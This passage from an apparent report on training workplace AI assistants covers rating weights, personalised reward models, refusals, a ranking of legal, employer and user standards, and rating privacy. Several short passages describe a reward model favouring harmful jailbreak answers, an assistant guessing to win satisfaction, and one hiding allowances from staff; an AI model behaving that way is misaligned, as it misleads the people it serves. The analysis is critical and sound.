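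| Reward model told the user's role | The role behind each rating and each new question | 85% |
| Separate models | Enough ratings from each role | 85% |
| Personal settings | A choice by each user | Up to 100% |

Balanced weights are the simplest to add. Each lawyer's rating would count five times and each salesperson's 0.56 times, so that both groups have equal influence. Weighted this way, 1,000 ratings give only about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. The company also has to decide what equal means. It could weight groups by headcount, by how many questions they ask or by how much a wrong answer harms them, and it can't tell from the ratings which is fair.

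A reward model that is given the user's role can learn that lawyers prefer the long answer and sales staff the short one. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) formalises such a model, in which the chance of preferring an answer depends on the rater's context as well as the question. The assistant must then be given each user's role, which should affect only matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, and not facts, such as the taxi limit.

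Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, tested a reward model of this kind on 800 pairs of answers from a Chinese consumer assistant. They gave it a profile of each user, with details such as age, education, region and how often the user left feedback. Its accuracy at predicting the preferred answer rose from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% that human annotators averaged. Most of the gain came from pairs that differed in style, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%. The profile did not help it recognise what the user needed. (For some pairs, the researchers assumed that users preferred a regenerated answer to the first one.)

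Writing different answers for different users worked less well. Hong and colleagues gave the same profiles to seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their reward model, which also received the profile, rated the adapted answers higher in only 45.2% of comparisons. The figure was 37.8% for law and 38.8% for professional look-ups, the categories closest to workplace questions. Assistants that shortened their answers more when given a profile tended to do worse. The overall figure rose to 49.9% when the researchers gave each type of user equal weight, so the result for personalisation depended on how they weighted users.

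No user judged those adapted answers, and a job title may be more useful than an age bracket. Still, the results suggest that a company should first use its users' roles to interpret their ratings, and separately test whether telling the assistant a user's role improves its answers.

Separate models need the most data. NVIDIA's 1,224 ratings, divided among ten departments, would leave about 122 for each, far too few to train a reward model. A single reward model might instead be able to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, a possibility that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that standard reward models struggle to use a person's history, and that even specially trained ones could improve considerably.

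### Tests with professional users

A small study at Adobe shows why a setting that users control may work better than a guess based on their role. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a company assistant to each user's expertise, inferred from their job and experience. They prompted it to give novices more steps and less jargon, and experts shorter answers. Thirteen users of Adobe's platform took two timed exams, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version.

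On questions where people used the assistant, they scored an average of 62.0% with the adapted version and 58.1% with the ordinary one. Novices and experts improved, but the four intermediate users did worse. People rated the adapted version slightly more helpful but found the work more mentally demanding, perhaps because novices had to read longer answers in limited time. When four of the novices later compared answers without time pressure, they found the adapted one more helpful 79% of the time. With so few people, chance could explain any of these differences. If the same person sometimes wants a short answer and sometimes a long one, a button for "shorter" or "more detail" would serve her better than a label in her profile.

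Li, Zhang and colleagues also considered detecting expertise from the way people write. In the exam, novices often copied the wording of the questions, so their messages contained more jargon than the experts' did. An automatic detector would probably have given the novices the expert version. *ExPerT* (2026) predicted expertise from what people asked and how they typed, with better results. Sixteen returning participants, with an average age of 23, rated unadapted answers 3.59 out of 5, answers adapted to their predicted expertise 3.98, and answers adapted to the level they reported 4.01. Asking people therefore works at least as well, and the employer doesn't have to record keystrokes.

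A company can also train an assistant on what people in one field have in common. In *DeepThink*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that users of an advertising platform began with brief, vague questions and asked for the details later. They had GPT-4-turbo imitate 15 real questions and play both the advertiser and the assistant for up to three turns. It then improved each answer with relevant information from the rest of the conversation. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 12,000 of the resulting examples, together with retrieved documents.

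On 7,801 real questions, the model scored 7.92% higher on average than the platform's existing assistant, which used GPT-4-turbo with RAG. Completeness improved by 12%. The researchers also report that "users" preferred the model's answers almost nine times in ten, but these "users" were GPT-4-turbo, which had also written and graded the training answers. Other language models also scored the new answers higher, but no advertiser tried the system. DeepThink is reasonable evidence that simulated follow-up questions make answers more complete. It used no user ratings and gave novices and experts the same full answers, so it does not help with disagreement among users.

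### When the user and the employer disagree

The assistant can give sales staff and lawyers the different answers they prefer if both versions are correct. But it has to tell the employee with the 85-euro taxi receipt that the firm will pay only 60 euros, even if he would prefer another answer. It also has to refuse to answer some questions, and people dislike refusals even more than errors.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared answers. Some answers were true and some false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with the true answers, then the false ones, then the refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A model rewarded only for satisfaction would therefore do better by guessing than by refusing when it lacks the answer.

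When there were only two refusals, explaining them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, which was still low. With four refusals, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The refusals also didn't make participants trust the other answers more. The questions covered general knowledge and nothing depended on the answers, so an employee with her own money at stake might value a refusal more, but only if she knew that the alternative was a wrong answer.

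In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals of potentially harmful requests. They asked 480 people to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious reason for each request, and collected 3,840 judgements. People preferred full answers whichever reason they imagined. The refusal they disliked least gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

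A company should be careful about copying this, because Zheng and colleagues' partial answers were deliberately vague and did not tell the user that anything was missing. If the assistant leaves an employee's tax question to the payroll office, it should tell her so, even if a vague reply would get better ratings.

There is a strong case for following users' preferences where users can judge for themselves. Hong and colleagues built their benchmark from answers that users had disliked. Excess length, misunderstood requests and unfinished tasks accounted for 63.8% of the faults, and factual errors for only 6.8%. Users can recognise the first three faults better than anyone else. The figure for factual errors may be low partly because users overlook them. That possibility is the main argument for expert standards, but experts are poor judges of what a newcomer finds clear.

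The argument for following company policy is that the employer pays the claim and is responsible for the advice. Colleagues who kept to the 60-euro limit would also have reason to object if a popular assistant promised someone else 85 euros. But an employer's interests can conflict with its staff's. An assistant that mentioned an allowance only if someone asked for it by name would save the employer money, and the rules might not forbid it.

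Putting all these judgements into one dataset would be a mistake, because the data would not record the standard behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. An employer who mixed thumbs-up with compliance labels might similarly get an assistant that broke the rules whenever doing so would please the user enough.

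Written rules can instead rank the standards. One defensible order is:

1. **The law and honesty towards the employee.** The assistant must not mislead her about what she is entitled to, even to save the firm money.
2. **The employer's current rules.** These include limits on which questions the assistant may answer.
3. **Expert standards.** The answer must be correct and include the conditions that apply.
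4. **The user's preferences.** She decides on length, tone and the amount of explanation.

In training, the first three can work as thresholds and the fourth as the score. The answer "Yes, you can claim the taxi" then fails, however many people like it. The correct answer passes, and if the firm allows exceptions, so does a version that adds how to request one. Users' ratings determine which of those two scores higher.

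Under this system, the company would not treat a thumbs-down on a correct refusal as a sign of a bad answer during training. It should still keep the rating, because if 200 employees dislike being told about the 60-euro limit, the travel team may want to reconsider it. A ranking can't settle everything, since the rules may not cover a case or may contradict one another. Somebody in the company has to decide those cases and record the decision.

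### Consent, privacy and frank ratings

To correct for raters' roles, a company needs to know something about who gave each rating, but privacy rules push it to store as little as possible. Shukla and colleagues report that having to remove personally identifiable information from questions and answers made data collection at NVIDIA harder, and that feedback systems have to respect company policies that ban storing personal information. NVInfo also logs the rephrased question, the search results and the prompts, any of which could repeat a personal detail.

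Storing a broad role, such as "sales", instead of a name is a sensible compromise, though it doesn't hide the identity of someone who is the only lawyer in the Lisbon office. Hong and colleagues reduced their users' profiles to broad categories and had a small, locally hosted model rewrite each question to remove identifying details. Such rewriting can also remove details that training needs. An employee's country and her child's date of birth may identify her, but they may also determine how much parental leave she gets, so nobody can check the assistant's answer without them.

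Intercom has published detailed rules for Fin's training data. According to Doyle (2025), in *AI model training and fine-tuning*, the company trains its models on Fin's conversations after removing direct and indirect identifiers of the people involved, along with names and addresses of client companies. It does not use conversations between customers and human agents. It also automatically excludes clients that:

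- have signed a business associate agreement, a US contract for handling health data
- host their data in the EU or Australia
- have already opted out
- negotiated their contracts before September 2025
- are using a trial account

Fin's product page lists only the first three exclusions, so a client needs to read the longer help page to find the rest. Other clients can opt out at any time, and Intercom processes requests within 30 days. From then on, it creates no new training data from that client's conversations, but it does not promise to remove what its models have already learned. Under this process, the customer who typed the question cannot opt out herself, because only the client company can make that choice.

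An employer that trains its own assistant decides both whether to collect the data and whether to use it. Its employees may find it hard to refuse to contribute, particularly if the assistant is the only quick way to get an answer from HR. Under a fair arrangement, they could use the assistant without contributing to training, and the employer would tell them, before they rate a response, who can see the rating and what the company will do with it.

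It is unclear whether employees rate frankly when their employer can read the ratings. The eBay users in Frik and colleagues' test mostly didn't mind being identified, but they did not depend on the company for a promotion. An employee might hesitate to give a thumbs-down to an answer about harassment or sick pay, or to an assistant that her manager likes. She might also avoid asking about harassment or sick pay, and no correction of the ratings could reveal that.

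A company could test this by storing the ratings of a random half of its staff without names, and telling them so. If experts judge the answers given to both halves equally good but the anonymous half gives more thumbs-down, the named ratings were probably too high. The company would still need to record each rater's department to check whether it was the lawyers who were holding back.
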